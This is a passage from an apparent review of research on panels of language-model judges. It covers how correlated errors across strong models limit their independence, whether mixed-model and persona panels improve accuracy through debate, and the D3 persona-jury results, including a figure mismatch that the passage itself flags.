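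Better models don't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Hossain and colleagues found the same in GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which averaged 92% accuracy but were together equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A panel of eleven that included much weaker models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

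### Did mixed panels help because of their personas?

Discussion significantly improved accuracy only in the mixed panels of seven, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Their accuracy had fallen from 61.3% during the debate, so debate and discussion together raised it by only three points.

In these panels, minority judges with a true belief gave up the right answer in 11.1% of discussions, while those with a false belief accepted it in 27.8%. In same-model panels of seven, minority judges gave up the right answer more often (16.5%) than they accepted it (8.6%).

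One reason may be that the false beliefs took hold less firmly. Before the debate, 61.3% of the answers in mixed panels of seven were right, compared with the 50% that the assigned beliefs alone would produce. When judges drift towards the majority and the majority is more often right, discussion will raise accuracy even if the judges learn nothing from each other's backgrounds.

Carro and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the models or the personas made the difference, because the mixed panels changed both at once. They also didn't test voting in mixed panels. To separate the effects of models and personas, researchers could run four kinds of panel on the same debates, using one model or several, each with and without demographic traits. If panels of several models did as well without the traits as with them, developers could leave the traits out.

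Personas improved agreement with human ratings in one study that varied them on a single model. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo play advocates for two chatbot answers and a jury that chose the better one. Five jurors without personas agreed with human ratings 81.3% of the time. With personas such as a retired ethics professor, a social worker and a technology entrepreneur, they agreed 85.1% of the time. Random sets of five from a pool of 50 personas did about as well, so the choice of personas hardly mattered.

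These personas gave jurors a professional point of view, whereas the ones in the technology debates gave them a belief that was often false. A juror looking for ethical problems may notice something that a juror looking for practical ones misses, even if both have the same facts wrong. This fits the results by task, where personas added 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing and role-play but only 0.5 on coding, mathematics and factual questions.

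The breakdown by task type needs some caution because it doesn't match the overall accuracy of 85.1%. Accuracy with personas was 80.9% on subjective tasks and 80.6% on objective ones, and no average of those two figures can be that high. Harrasse and colleagues also measured agreement with people's preferences, so a jury could score well by sharing the raters' mistakes. The closest evidence on contested factual claims is the half-point gain on objective tasks, which is too small to justify relying on personas to correct a panel's errors.
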